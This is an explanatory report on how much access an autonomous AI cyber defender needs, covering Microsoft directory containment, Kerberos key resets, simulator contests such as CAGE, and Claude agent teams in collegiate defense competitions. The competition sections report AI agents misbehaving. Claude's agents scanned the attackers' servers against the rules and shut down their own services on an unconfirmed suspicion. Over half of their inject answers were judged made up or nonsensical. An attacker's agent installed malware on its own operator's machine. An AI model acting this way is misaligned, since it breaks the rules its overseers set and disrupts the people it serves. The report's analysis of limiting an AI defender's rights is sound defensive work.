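Disabling an account prevents new logins but doesn't always end open sessions. After a login, the user's software presents tokens in place of the password. Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory, issues an access token and a refresh token. The access token lets the software use a service and lasts an hour by default. The software can exchange the refresh token for a new access token without asking the user to log in again.

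Suppose the defender discovers at 2:00 that the intruder is reading an employee's email with stolen tokens. The defender disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens, so the intruder can't obtain new access tokens. But CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens CM0077* (2025) notes that nobody can revoke an access token, so one issued at 1:55 could work until 2:55. Microsoft has a feature that prevents this, but only for applications that support it.

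Many web applications also issue their own session tokens, which Entra can't revoke. Microsoft advises linking these applications to the directory so that they drop disabled users automatically, but the link usually updates only every 20 to 40 minutes. To end every session immediately, a defender would also need rights in each application.

A company that links its own directory to Entra has to disable a compromised account in both. Microsoft recommends resetting the user's password twice in the company's directory, because domain controllers take time to copy a change to one another, and an intruder could use that delay to log in with a stolen hash of the old password.

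In 2026 Microsoft introduced Entra SOC Identity Responder, a narrow role for this work. *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (Asböck, 2026) lists its four permissions: disabling accounts, re-enabling them, revoking refresh tokens and resetting passwords. The role works only on accounts without administrator roles, and a company can restrict it further to one part of its staff. Microsoft's documentation now lists it as the least privileged role for containing accounts, according to EntraDiff's *Least privileged roles by task* (2026), which tracks changes to that documentation.

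An intruder who captured a defender with this role could still re-enable accounts that analysts had disabled, or reset an employee's password and log in as that employee, unless the login also required a second factor. The defender doesn't need the right to reset passwords to stop an attack, because the intruder can't log in to a disabled account. The help desk could reset the password when the employee needs the account back.

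Vendors already sell AI agents that contain attacks autonomously. Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* describes one that acts on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts when it is highly confident of an attack. The vendor claims the agent takes less than two minutes on average and 21 seconds at its fastest.

### Why top administrators' accounts are different

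Many companies divide their administrators into tiers. Under Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges*, tier 0 controls the directory, tier 1 runs the company's servers, and tier 2 looks after employees' computers. An administrator can't use a higher-tier account to log in to a lower-tier machine, because the login might leave a credential there for an intruder to find.

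This rule would have interrupted the attack on the 1,000-host company at step 3. The administrator who once repaired the laptop would have used an account that worked only on employees' computers, so the intruder could not have used it to log in to the domain controller in step 5.

Microsoft now recommends the original model only for certain isolated networks. The replacement, described in *Design an enterprise access architecture*, also covers cloud services and AI agents with their own identities. The top tier is now called the "control plane", but the strict separation remains.

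Tiers also limit who can reset whose password. Microsoft gives the example of a help desk agent who can reset every password in a department that includes a domain administrator. The agent could reset that administrator's password, log in and control the whole directory. Any help desk agent or security program that can reset a top administrator's password therefore effectively has that administrator's rights.

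Windows directories have a built-in safeguard against this. Each keeps a template of permissions for its most powerful accounts. Every 60 minutes, a process compares those accounts with the template and resets any permissions that differ. If the company gave its defender rights over every account in a department, the defender would lose its rights over any domain administrator there within about an hour. According to Microsoft's *Appendix C*, by default only the top administrator groups can change the template.

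The cloud directory has a similar limit. Six of its general administrator roles can reset an ordinary employee's password, but Microsoft lists only two current roles, Global Administrator and Privileged Authentication Administrator, that can reset a Global Administrator's password.

Only the same two roles can disable a Global Administrator's account. Disabling an account is a weaker power than resetting its password because it doesn't let anyone log in as the administrator, but a program that could disable every administrator could lock the company out of its own systems. Microsoft's standard roles don't separate the two powers at this level, so a defender that has to disable a stolen Global Administrator account also gets the power to take it over.

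The company can avoid this for attacks on its own network. The defender could immediately block the stolen account with Microsoft's "contain user" action and leave a human administrator to disable and reset it.

If the company lets the defender reset top administrators' passwords, it has to protect the defender as carefully as a domain controller. Under Microsoft's guidance, any system that can manage or broker access to privileged roles belongs in the top tier, and only equally trusted systems should administer it. The server the defender runs on and the accounts of the engineers who maintain it need the same protection.

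A defender can also belong in the top tier without holding a role in the directory. UT Austin's version of the scheme, the *Permission Tier Model*, puts everything with "direct or indirect administrative control" of the directory in that tier. By that definition, an EDR console that can run commands on a domain controller would qualify.

### Forged tickets and the directory's master key

Resetting passwords may not be enough to expel an intruder who has taken over a domain controller. When an employee logs in to a Windows network, a domain controller issues a ticket, which the employee's computer uses to access other machines without sending the password again. The domain controllers protect these tickets with a master key derived from the password of a special account called krbtgt.

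An intruder who has copied the master key can forge tickets for any user, including a domain administrator. Resetting the administrator's password doesn't stop the intruder, because the tickets depend on the master key. In the 1,000-host company, the intruder logs in to the domain controller at step 5, so from then on the defender has to assume the intruder has the key.

Resetting the key once isn't enough either, because the directory remembers the current key and the one before it. Call the stolen key A:

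1. Before any reset, A is the current key and forged tickets work.
2. After one reset, B is the current key and A is the previous one. A domain controller that can't read a ticket with B tries A, so forged tickets still work.
3. After another reset, C is the current key and B is the previous one. The directory has forgotten A, and tickets forged with it stop working.

The overlap keeps genuine tickets valid while the change spreads between domain controllers. Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* tells administrators to wait 10 hours, the default maximum life of a ticket, between resets. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice CM0050* (2025) gives the same minimum. The intruder can keep using the stolen key during the wait.

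Experts disagree about whether to shorten the wait in an emergency. Resetting the key twice quickly shuts out the stolen key sooner but forces everyone on the network to log in again. *Reset krbtgt Password*, an answer on Microsoft's help forum, calls this desirable when a company suspects that someone has stolen the key. Microsoft says in a list of answers from its field engineers that the 10-hour gap reduces disruption but may add nothing to security. *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide*, from the security consultancy FRSecure, advises against ever using the quick method. Application servers may need restarting, domain controllers may fall out of step, and the restarts may destroy evidence.

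The better choice probably depends on whether the intruder is still active. If the intruder is about to encrypt 1,000 hosts, a day of broken logins is worth accepting. If the defender has already blocked every account and machine the intruder was using, the company can more safely wait. Neither method works while the intruder controls a domain controller, because the intruder can copy the new key.

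Administrators normally use a domain administrator's account to reset the krbtgt password. Lancaster City Council does so in *Changing the "krbtgt" Account Password*, a procedure it follows every six months, with 24 hours between the two resets. The reset may not need such broad rights. A program that could perform only this reset would not learn the new key, because the directory ignores the password entered and generates its own. The program could still disrupt logins across the network by repeating the reset too soon.

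In the 2026 final of the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, ten student teams and an AI team defended networks against about 30 human attackers. In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, Qweary (2026) recounts attacking one of the student teams. The attackers controlled its directory within 15 minutes and forged a ticket. The students' countermeasures forced Qweary to make new tickets twice that day, but the students never completed the second key reset, so the last ticket, which Qweary had saved, still worked the next day.

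Qweary calls the students the best team they had faced, and says that only the students kept their services running when malware planted on every team's network went off. The account comes from one attacker and doesn't explain why the students left the reset unfinished. The second reset has to wait many hours after the first, so it is easy to forget during an attack. Software could schedule it as soon as the first was complete, but a language model that kept the schedule only in its working notes might also lose track of it.

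### Repairing the machines

The defender needs administrator rights on the laptop, or root rights on a Linux machine, to stop the intruder's programs and delete the extra account from step 2. The EDR sensor normally has these rights already. Quarantining a malicious file instead of deleting it preserves the evidence for investigators.

Because the defender can't be sure it has found everything the intruder left, the safer option is to erase the disk and install a clean copy of the system. CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host CM0027* warns that this may lose any data entered since the last clean backup, and that files rescued from the infected machine may bring the intruder's software back. Rebuilding also erases the evidence on the disk.

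A company's device-management system can usually wipe a laptop remotely. Microsoft notes that nobody can recover the data afterwards, and that the laptop must be connected to the internet to receive the command. An isolated laptop might therefore never receive it unless the company had exempted its device-management service from isolation.

A defender that restores servers from backup needs rights in the backup system. Anyone who can read a backup of the domain controller can copy its password database. AdminDroid, a software vendor, puts backup servers in the same top tier as domain controllers.

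The right to delete backups is even more dangerous. CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* recommends keeping backups offline because many ransomware programs look for accessible backups and delete or encrypt them. The defender can't reach an offline backup either, so a person has to connect it before the defender can restore anything. This slows recovery, but an intruder who captures the defender can't destroy the company's last copy of its data.

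**Reverting a virtual machine.** Many servers are virtual machines, and the software that manages them can save a server's state and return to it later. The defender can use this to restore a server in minutes without logging in to it. Reverting discards every change made after the save, including any traces of the intruder, unless the defender first copies the current state.

Full administrator rights in the same software would also let the defender delete every virtual server or copy a virtual domain controller's disk. To collect evidence, the defender needs only permission to save a server's state. If the product separates these rights, a company could give the defender that permission and leave reverting and deleting to people.

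The defender needs the right to install software on the affected hosts to patch the flaw that let the intruder in. Companies usually install updates from a central system, and anyone who controls that system can run a program on every host it serves. Many patches require a restart, which erases the machine's memory, so the defender has to copy the memory before patching if investigators need it.

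**Changing security settings.** In step 6 the intruder weakened the antivirus settings that the domain controller distributes. The defender needs the right to edit those settings to restore them. An intruder who took control of the defender could use the same right to weaken them again on every host at once.

Stricter settings can also stop legitimate programs from working. As Prinos and Brush explain, Microsoft advises companies to spend 30 days recording what a new rule would block before enforcing it. A defender that changes settings during an attack has to skip that test.

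### A test of language models that choose security settings

In May 2026, Prinos and Brush tested two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cisco's small security model Foundation-Sec-8B, on this last job. They used NodeZero, an automated attacker made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. The lab had eight hosts: three domain controllers, three other Windows servers, a Windows workstation and a Linux machine.

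Each trial began with a NodeZero attack on the lab. The model then received the results and a catalog of 26 policies for Microsoft Defender and Windows. It could enforce a policy, turn it off or, for most policies, set it to only log what it would have blocked. A fixed program checked that the model's choices were in the catalog, stayed within a budget representing staff time and, by the program's estimate, didn't help the attacker. The test software then installed the policies, and NodeZero attacked again. The model didn't need a login on any host, but the test software needed administrator rights on the machines it changed.

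Each model ran four trials. In six of the eight trials, they settled on the same three policies, two against stealing credentials and one against running commands on other machines. They didn't always enforce these policies. In one trial Claude switched two of the three back to logging only, and in another the Cisco model enforced nothing.

The trials gave little evidence that the models' choices made the lab safer. Between the first and last attack, the share of attack events that the lab prevented rose in three trials, fell in three and stayed the same in two. One of the increases came in the trial where the Cisco model enforced nothing.

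Defender's automatic containment, which the models did not control, made most of the recorded blocks. Rules the models chose accounted for 30 of 1,624 recorded blocks in Claude's trials and 21 of 3,134 in the Cisco model's. These figures probably understate the rules' effect, because Defender logs every containment block but logs a rule's blocks only once an hour for each process. Even so, the main rule against credential theft fired mostly on ordinary Windows processes.

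The containment was also inconsistent. Two opening attacks, run two days apart with the same settings, produced 111 and 991 containment blocks. Defender contained essentially one account, the one NodeZero used to get in, but not the administrator accounts that NodeZero also used. In a real attack, the intruder could have continued with those accounts.

In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs raised the hosts' risk levels. Defender then contained user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero so early that several attacks in a row produced almost no data. The researchers wrote software to clear the alerts and release the machines, but a person had to release the contained accounts by hand in Microsoft's portal. An AI defender working alongside this product would also have needed a person to release any account the product contained by mistake.

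Prinos and Brush ran the trials mainly to try out their testing method, and they used one product and one attacker. The lab had no employees at work, so the trials couldn't show how often the chosen policies would have interrupted legitimate business.

### The least right for each step

In the 1,000-host company, expelling the intruder requires much broader rights from step 3, when the intruder finds the administrator's credential. Until then, the defender needs rights over only one laptop and one ordinary account. Afterwards, someone has to use top-tier rights, but that can be a human administrator if the defender contains the stolen account in the meantime. The table assumes the company links its own directory to Microsoft's cloud directory.

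| Expulsion step | Least right that suffices | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| End the employee's cloud sessions | Entra SOC Identity Responder | No, but the employee can log in again |
| Disable the employee's account | Entra SOC Identity Responder, plus a right to disable ordinary accounts in the company's own directory | Yes |
| Remove the malware and extra account from the laptop | Administrator on that laptop | Yes if the defender quarantines the files and disables the account; no if it deletes them |
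| Wipe and rebuild the laptop | Permission to wipe it through the device-management system | No |
| Contain the stolen administrator account | Permission to contain users through the EDR console | Yes, but ending it early takes a Global Administrator |
| Disable the stolen and spare administrator accounts | Domain administrator or equivalent; for a Global Administrator's cloud account, Privileged Authentication Administrator | Yes |
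| Reset the stolen administrator account's password | The same rights as for disabling it | No, but an administrator can set another password |
| Reset the master key twice | Domain administrator in normal practice | No |
| Restore the antivirus settings | Permission to edit those settings, which affect every host | Yes, if the defender saves the previous settings |
| Patch the flaw that let the intruder in | Permission to install updates on the affected hosts | Usually, by uninstalling the patch |
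| Restore an encrypted server | Permission to restore it in the backup system or virtual-machine manager | Only if someone first copies the server's current state |

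## What automated competitions show about access and performance

A company deciding how much access to give an autonomous defender would want to know how much worse it performs with less. Public contests don't normally answer this, because the organizers, who decide exactly what each system can touch, give every competitor the same access. The scores show how well each system used that access.

### DARPA's two contests

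In the 2016 final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, each system could replace its flawed programs with patched versions and filter the network traffic that reached them. The systems had no staff accounts to disable or directory to protect. With similar access at the 1,000-host company, a defender could patch the order server and adjust the firewall in front of it, but could do nothing about the administrator's stolen credential.

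In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which held its final in August 2025, competing systems had to produce patches but had no control over a live network. According to AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), each system received a series of challenges, sometimes several at once, and had limited time to find and fix the flaws in them. The systems submitted their answers to the organizers through a programming interface. Three unscored practice rounds preceded the single scored round.

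A company could use such a system to write patches and have people install them, without ever giving the system permission to install software on every host. The contest didn't test whether a system could stop an intruder who had already broken in.

### What an agent can see and do in CAGE 2

The CAGE challenges come closer to a defender's work. TTCP, a defense research partnership of five English-speaking countries, runs them in a network simulator called CybORG. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* lists the first contest in August 2021 and the second, CAGE 2, from April to July 2022. Researchers have studied CAGE 2 the most.

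The organizers describe it in detail in Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. The network belongs to an imaginary factory and has 13 hosts in three parts:

- five user computers
- three enterprise servers and a machine for the defender
- an operational server, which the factory depends on, and three other operational hosts

The attacker begins with full control of one user computer, and the defender can't remove the attacker from it. Firewalls stop the attacker from going straight from the user computers to the operational server, so the attacker has to take over an enterprise server first.

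At each step, the defending agent sees 52 bits about the attacker, four for each host, though these bits can be wrong. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) explains that two of the four show whether the attacker has scanned or exploited the host, and the other two show whether the attacker has no access, ordinary access or administrator access.

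The agent then chooses one action:

- **Monitor** looks for suspicious activity across the whole network.
- **Analyse** examines one host more closely.
- **Remove** expels the attacker from a host, but fails if the attacker already has administrator access there.
- **Restore** returns a host to a known clean state. This expels the attacker at any level of access but interrupts the host's work.
- **Decoy** sets up a fake service on a host. An attack on the fake service fails and wastes the attacker's time.

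Kiely and colleagues list eight kinds of decoy. Together with Analyse, Remove and Restore, these make 11 actions that need a target, which gives 143 choices across 13 hosts. Monitor and a Sleep action that does nothing bring the total to 145.

The agent can restore any machine on the network, including the operational server, at any step without asking anyone. But none of its 145 actions isolates a host, disables an account or resets a password, which a defender would need to do against the attack on the 1,000-host company.

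### Scoring an episode

A CAGE 2 agent can only lose points, so a perfect score is zero. Kiely and colleagues give the score for each step as

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i

Here h is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has administrator access, and s is the number of servers on which it has that access. The formula subtracts 1 from h because the attacker always controls the starting computer. The variable r is 1 if the agent restores a host and 0 otherwise, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) specifies which hosts are ordinary and which are servers.

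| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has administrator access to a user computer, apart from the starting one | 0.1 per step |
| Attacker has administrator access to an operational host | 0.1 per step |
| Attacker has administrator access to an enterprise server | 1 per step |
| Attacker has administrator access to the operational server | 1 per step |
| Agent restores any host | 1 each time |
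| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 each time |

The other actions are free, and so is an attacker who has only ordinary access. Here is a short invented episode:

| Step | Attacker | Agent | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the other user computers | Monitor | 0 |
| 2 | Finds the services on one of them | Monitor | 0 |
| 3 | Exploits a service and gains ordinary access | Monitor | 0 |
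| 4 | Gains administrator access to that computer | Monitor | 0.1 |
| 5 | Finds the services on an enterprise server | Monitor | 0.1 |
| 6 | Exploits a service and gains ordinary access | Monitor | 0.1 |
| 7 | Gains administrator access to the server | Analyse the server | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| 8 | Scans for the next target | Restore the server | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |

The agent loses 2.5 points in total. It would have lost only 0.5 if it had used Remove on the server before the attacker gained administrator access in step 7. By step 8 Remove no longer works and the agent has to restore the server. The penalty for this is the same as for leaving the attacker there one more step, so restoring the server saves points from step 9. Restoring the user computer would take ten steps to make up for its penalty, because the agent loses only 0.1 points for each step the attacker is there.

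These penalties strongly affect what agents learn. Bates and colleagues trained agents in a corrected version of CAGE 2 with the standard penalties. In a 100-step episode, the agents restored hosts about 86 times on average, and 57 of those restorations were on enterprise servers. They rarely restored user computers, so the attacker kept coming back to the servers.

The researchers also trained agents with a much simpler reward of one point for each step on which the attacker was still in the user network and had compromised nothing new. These agents restored hosts 66 times per episode, nearly always user computers. The attacker gained administrator access to enterprise servers 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 times under the standard penalties. But it disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03, and the worst episodes were worse than those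 under the standard penalties.

No company would accept either kind of agent, because even the second kind restored each user computer about 13 times in 100 steps. Learning to use Restore this way makes sense in CAGE 2, where the penalty is one point and no simulated employee loses work.

### The same access, very different results

The agents that teams submitted to CAGE 2 had identical access, with the same 145 actions, but differences in training led to widely varying scores. Kiely and colleagues tested each agent against two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander. B-line is given the network's layout and heads for the operational server, while Meander explores each part of the network before moving on. Over 100 steps, the best agent against B-line lost about 11 points and the worst lost more than 50. Against Meander, the best lost between 16 and 17 points and the worst lost more than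 65.

The strongest agents also relied on different permissions. One mostly analyzed hosts and removed attackers before they gained administrator access. Two others used decoys heavily. Their scores were fairly close, which suggests that an agent could do without some of its permissions if it trained with only the rest. The contest didn't test this, because every agent kept all its permissions and could fall back on the ones it seldom used.

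### Adding isolation

*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) adds the ability to isolate a host, which CAGE 2 agents had lacked. Isolation leaves the attacker's software on the host, as it does on a real network.

The agent loses 0.2 points for isolating a user computer, 0.4 for an enterprise server and 0.5 for an operational machine. It still loses 1 point for restoring a machine. The researchers also added a Patch action. Each patch adds 30 percentage points to the chance that an attack on the host fails, and each attack subtracts 35.

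Agents learned about equally well in the original version and the new one. The experiment wasn't designed to measure what isolation adds. The researchers removed all the decoys at the same time, so isolation and patching may have made up for the loss. They also removed Monitor as a choice, because the simulator already runs it after every step.

The scores are also on different scales. In the new version, a step with no penalty earns 2.5 points, and a step with a penalty of 13.1 earns −2.5. That penalty was the worst the researchers had recorded from an agent acting at random. They compared the shapes of the two learning curves but did not count how many machines the attacker took over in each version. They add that some of their training runs may have been too short.

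To measure how much isolation helps, researchers would have to train one set of agents with it and another without it, keep everything else the same, and measure damage the same way for both. A company could then weigh the difference in damage against the risk of letting its defender disconnect machines.

### Taking decoys away

Bates and colleagues came closer to this kind of test in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator. They trained some agents that could only scan the network and restore a machine, and others that could also place decoys. They measured the highest number of compromised machines at any point in each step, averaged over networks of 2 to 50 machines.

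Decoys helped agents that earned a point for each step with no compromised machines, reducing the average number of compromised machines from 4.6 to 2.7. With the four other rewards that the researchers tried, agents did slightly worse with decoys, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Decoys give an agent an extra action to learn, which may have canceled out their benefit.

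The order of moves mattered much more. In the 50-machine network under the one-point reward, decoys cut the average number of compromised machines from 12.7 to 1.4 when the agent moved before the attacker in each step. When the attacker moved first, the average was 0.9 with or without decoys. The attacker attacked on 90% of steps, and the agent restored the machine each time. A decoy is useful only if it is in place before the attack, so the benefit of permission to deploy decoys depended on who moved first.

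This does measure what a permission is worth, but a company has little reason to withhold decoys. The permissions it would most like to withhold are isolating hosts, restoring them and changing administrators' accounts. Neither Bates and colleagues nor Tholl and colleagues removed those permissions to measure the loss. They also didn't test how much visibility the agent needs by hiding part of what it sees. A company therefore can't learn from these contests which permissions its defender could do without.

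### Five defenders with partial views

CAGE 4, which ran in 2024, splits the defense among five agents. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a military base whose network is divided into security zones. Four agents defend one zone each, and the fifth defends the three zones of the headquarters. No agent defends the contractor's network that connects to the base, and the attacker always keeps a foothold there.

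Each agent receives alerts only from its own zones. An agent with one zone sees 92 numbers:

- 1 for the current phase of the mission
- 27 for which zone it is in, which connections it has blocked and which ones the base's policy says it should block
- 32 for alerts about suspicious programs and connections on up to 16 hosts
- 32 for messages from the other four agents, at eight bits each

The headquarters agent sees 210 values because it gets three sets of zone and host information. Eight bits can carry only 256 different messages, enough for a simple warning but not for a copy of the logs.

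An agent can analyze, clean or restore hosts in its zones, set up decoys there, and block traffic between its zones and others. It still can't isolate a single host. The policy on blocking is roughly equivalent to authority, as the term is used for human staff. The agent can see which connections it should block, but it can also block others, and it loses points if that stops someone from working.

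In this version, every host also has a simulated user, and the agents lose points when a user can't work. During the mission in Operational Zone A, they lose 10 points for each failed attempt to work there, as many as for an attacker's disruption of the zone. Restoring a host takes five steps, so the agents would lose 50 points if its user tried to work during every step. An agent that restored hosts as freely as the CAGE 2 agents did would score very badly.

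Wang and Dechene (2024), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic in Autonomous Cyber Defense*, trained some agents for CAGE 4 separately and others with a shared evaluator with access to all five agents' observations. After training, each agent had access only to its own observations. With PPO, the training method that most of the best CAGE 2 agents used, the two groups performed about equally well. With an older method, the agents trained with the shared evaluator performed better.

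Wang and Dechene suggest that sharing information made little difference with PPO because agents in separate zones have little effect on one another. They also cite an earlier simulation study in which agents that could send messages did better than agents that couldn't, so sharing some information may still help.

Training covered only the first phase of the mission, before the 10-point penalties apply, and used episodes of 50 steps, while the official test uses 500, so the scores can't be compared with the contest's. The experiment also didn't include a test of one agent that could see and control the whole base, so it doesn't show how much protection is lost by dividing the work.

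The case for dividing network defense among several agents is partly practical. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) argues that a single agent scales poorly to a large company's network, though it also describes cooperating agents as costly to develop. The language-model defender that matched the best submission to CAGE 2 didn't face this scaling problem, because one agent watches the whole network in CAGE 2, which has just 13 hosts.

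### What the simulators leave out

Tholl and colleagues note that nobody uses agents trained in CybORG to defend real networks. Besides simulating networks, CybORG can run on real machines in Amazon's cloud. In 2023, Bates and colleagues reported that its developers had used this to check that actions and observations matched the simulation. The check is good evidence that the simulated actions behave as intended, but it doesn't cover problems that the simulation leaves out.

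CAGE 4 always includes an attacker. The attacker's fast scans raise an alert 75% of the time and its slow scans 25% of the time, while each action by an ordinary user has a 1% chance of raising a false alert. An agent that reacts quickly to alerts will often be right. At the supercomputing center, almost no alerts came from successful attacks, so reacting that quickly would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

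In CAGE 2, agents and attackers take turns, but a real attacker doesn't wait for the defender to move. Results became much worse when Bates and colleagues varied the order of moves in Yawning Titan, so that the attacker sometimes acted twice in a row. Agents with decoys and the one-point reward averaged 6.9 compromised machines with the varied order, up from 0.9 when the attacker always moved first.

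A valid action in CAGE 2 has some chance of failing, but under TTCP's rules for CAGE 4, the defender's actions never fail at random. On a real network, an isolation order can arrive late, and an intruder may be able to undo it.

The original CAGE 2 also had unintended faults. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that some decoys didn't work as intended and that only certain kinds of attack reliably triggered the penalty. On some hosts the agent often received no sign of an attack. Some of the differences between the submitted agents may come from how well they happened to fit these faults.

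The agent in CAGE 2 can act on all 13 hosts from the first step without logging in, obtaining a token or asking for approval. The simulation therefore can't show how a defender would perform if it had to request access to each host, or how long each request would take. It also leaves out the company's hardest decision, which is whether to give the defender a top administrator's rights over the directory.

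The attacker in these competitions can scan, exploit and disrupt hosts, and in CAGE 4 can also check for decoys or withdraw from a host, but it cannot take over the defending agent, steal its credentials or send false messages to the other agents. An agent with the power to restore every host therefore loses points only if it uses that power badly itself. The scores include the benefits of broad access but not the damage an attacker could do with it, so a company that chose its defender's permissions by these scores would probably grant too many.

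## AI teams with full administrative control in live competitions

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), a team runs a network of working machines and can do almost anything an administrator can, whereas an agent in a simulator can take only the actions its programmers wrote. Anthropic has entered teams of agents running its model Claude since 2025. Their results are probably the best public evidence of how a language model behaves with that much access.

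### How the competition works

CIAS, a research center at the University of Texas at San Antonio, started CCDC in 2005 to test how well students can protect a company's network. Each team of up to eight students takes over a network full of weaknesses. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) describes the students as the network's administrators. Professional attackers try to break in throughout the competition, while volunteers playing the company's staff and customers send the team business tasks, called injects.

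The rules limit what a team may do with its administrative rights. Under NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national rules for the 2026 season, a team may not move a scored service to another machine without permission or start a conversation with the attackers during play. If it attacks anything outside its own network, the organizers disqualify it immediately.

Teams earn points by keeping services such as email running and by completing injects. They lose points when attackers break in, when services fall short of the required uptime, and when they ask the organizers to recover a system. A thorough incident report can reduce the penalty for a break-in.

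Scoring weights vary by region. NECCDL, a regional organizer, bases half of the score on services, and attackers can take away up to 50% of the possible points. Under those weights, in a hypothetical 16-hour contest worth 100 points with ten equally important services, each service would earn 50 ÷ (10 × 16), or about 0.3 points an hour. A team that shut down all ten services for an hour would lose about 3 points, while unchecked attackers could take away 50. Taking a service down briefly to remove an attacker therefore makes sense, provided the attacker is really there.

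The 2026 national final also penalized break-ins heavily. The student team that Qweary attacked earned fewer than 1,000 points for its services, while the organizers accepted attack reports against it worth over 2,500 points.

### Claude's results

The first two results in the table come from Anthropic (2025), the third from Qweary's *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (2026), and the fourth from *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

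| Event | Claude's place | How its situation differed from the students' |
|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | Attackers targeted it less aggressively |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | It had no physical devices to defend, such as security cameras |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | It had 30 to 40 agents, and no camera, thermal printer or industrial control panel |
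| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | It had up to 32 agents, while each student team had eight members |

The exemptions probably helped Claude, because it had no control panel to attack. In March 2026, one attacker repeatedly set off the lights and sirens on every panel that the student teams had left connected, and teams that unplugged theirs lost points.

The national rules exclude exhibition teams from the official placings, and Claude's team could only have been an exhibition team because competitors must be full-time students. That explains why Dakota State University's victory announcement, *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026), counts only ten teams. By the Times's count, Claude still finished ahead of four student teams that had won regional contests.

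The four placings can't be used to measure how quickly Claude improved, because the models, the number of agents and the opposition all changed. In the first contest, Anthropic's researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated tool for running commands. By March 2026, Anthropic was giving each student team $100 worth of Claude use, so Claude's competitors could use it too. At the national final, the two attackers assigned to the AI team, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, also used Claude to organize and carry out many of their attacks.

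Anthropic says that in 2025, dividing the work among specialized agents, such as one for hardening the network and another for incident response, helped Claude keep services running through attacks that hurt human teams more. In March 2026, Claude had less uptime and lost more points to attackers than most student teams. Qweary believes it answered more injects than all the other teams combined, but the judges found over half of its answers nonsensical, made up or incomplete.

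### Two failures in March 2026

On the second day of the March regional, volunteers asked every team to print a message on its thermal printer. Claude's team didn't have one, so the agents used an ordinary printer and addressed their message to the attackers. They boasted that they never slept, and claimed to have found the attackers' malware control server and several backdoors, including an account named svc_backup.

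Qweary had planted that account as a decoy, hoping the agents would remove it and overlook better-hidden ways in. At Qweary's suggestion, the attackers replied that the agents had the wrong server. They also hinted that the agents should look more closely at their own services and at files they assumed were theirs.

Just after the reply, another attacker took down the AI team's router. When it came back, the agents began restoring services but then started shutting them off, apparently to remove malware they thought the attackers had hidden in them. The agents eventually corrected themselves, but this took a long time, and many services were slow to recover.

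The agents then began scanning and probing the attackers' real control servers. Qweary reported this, and the organizers spoke to the AI team about the rules. They evidently didn't disqualify the team, since it finished fifth. The organizers seem to have been lenient in general, as one student team negotiated with the attackers during the contest and got its ransomed machines back in exchange for doing squats.

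No second account of either failure seems to be public, and the Times article covers only the April final. Qweary is knowledgeable but not neutral, having proposed the reply and built an attack tool that runs on Claude. Qweary was also on the attackers' side, and could see services go down but not why the agents shut them off. The router failure is another possible cause of the shutdowns, because agents that found broken services after an outage might have suspected malware without any prompting. The scanning is easier to establish because the organizers acted on it.

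### Excess access, poor judgment and lost memory

The rules forbade the agents from scanning the attackers' machines, but the agents did so anyway because nothing on the network stopped them. A restriction on outgoing connections would have prevented the scans even if the agents' judgment had been just as poor.

A CCDC team may stop its own services, and sometimes it should. The attackers' hint was plausible because they had hidden other ways in, so it made sense for the agents to inspect the services. But the agents seem to have started shutting them off before confirming that anything was wrong. The outage resulted from both their mistaken suspicion and the administrative rights that let them act on it.

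Claude's worst failures in 2025, like the poor inject answers, were unrelated to excess access. One server that year played a text animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged in. The animation filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Software then summarized the session for a new copy of Claude, which no longer had the information that it was trying to log in. In Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, Keane Lucas of Anthropic says a person could have stopped the animation with a keystroke. In a qualifying contest, Claude eventually began producing what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination" instead of working.

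The April final probably included another example of poor judgment. While Cowen was at lunch, one of his agents noticed that a defending team had installed new software. The agent looked up the program's default password and used it to break in. The Times doesn't name the team, but Cowen and Anderson were assigned to Claude's. If it was Claude's, its agents created the weakness using their right to install software, but they could have prevented the break-in by changing the password.

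Students with full rights made serious mistakes too. Besides leaving its second key reset unfinished, the team that Qweary attacked created a spare domain administrator account and left its password in a server's command history. Qweary found the password, and several attackers used the account for much of the contest. The attackers' agents weren't reliable either. One began installing malware on its own operator's machine to learn what the malware could do.

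### What narrower rights would have cost in points

Filtering the traffic leaving the AI team's network could have prevented the scan with little downside, because teams gain nothing from probing the attackers. The filter would have had to run on equipment the agents didn't control, or they could have removed it. It would also have had to let ordinary traffic through, because the simulated staff need outside connections and the rules ban tools that cut all outgoing connections.

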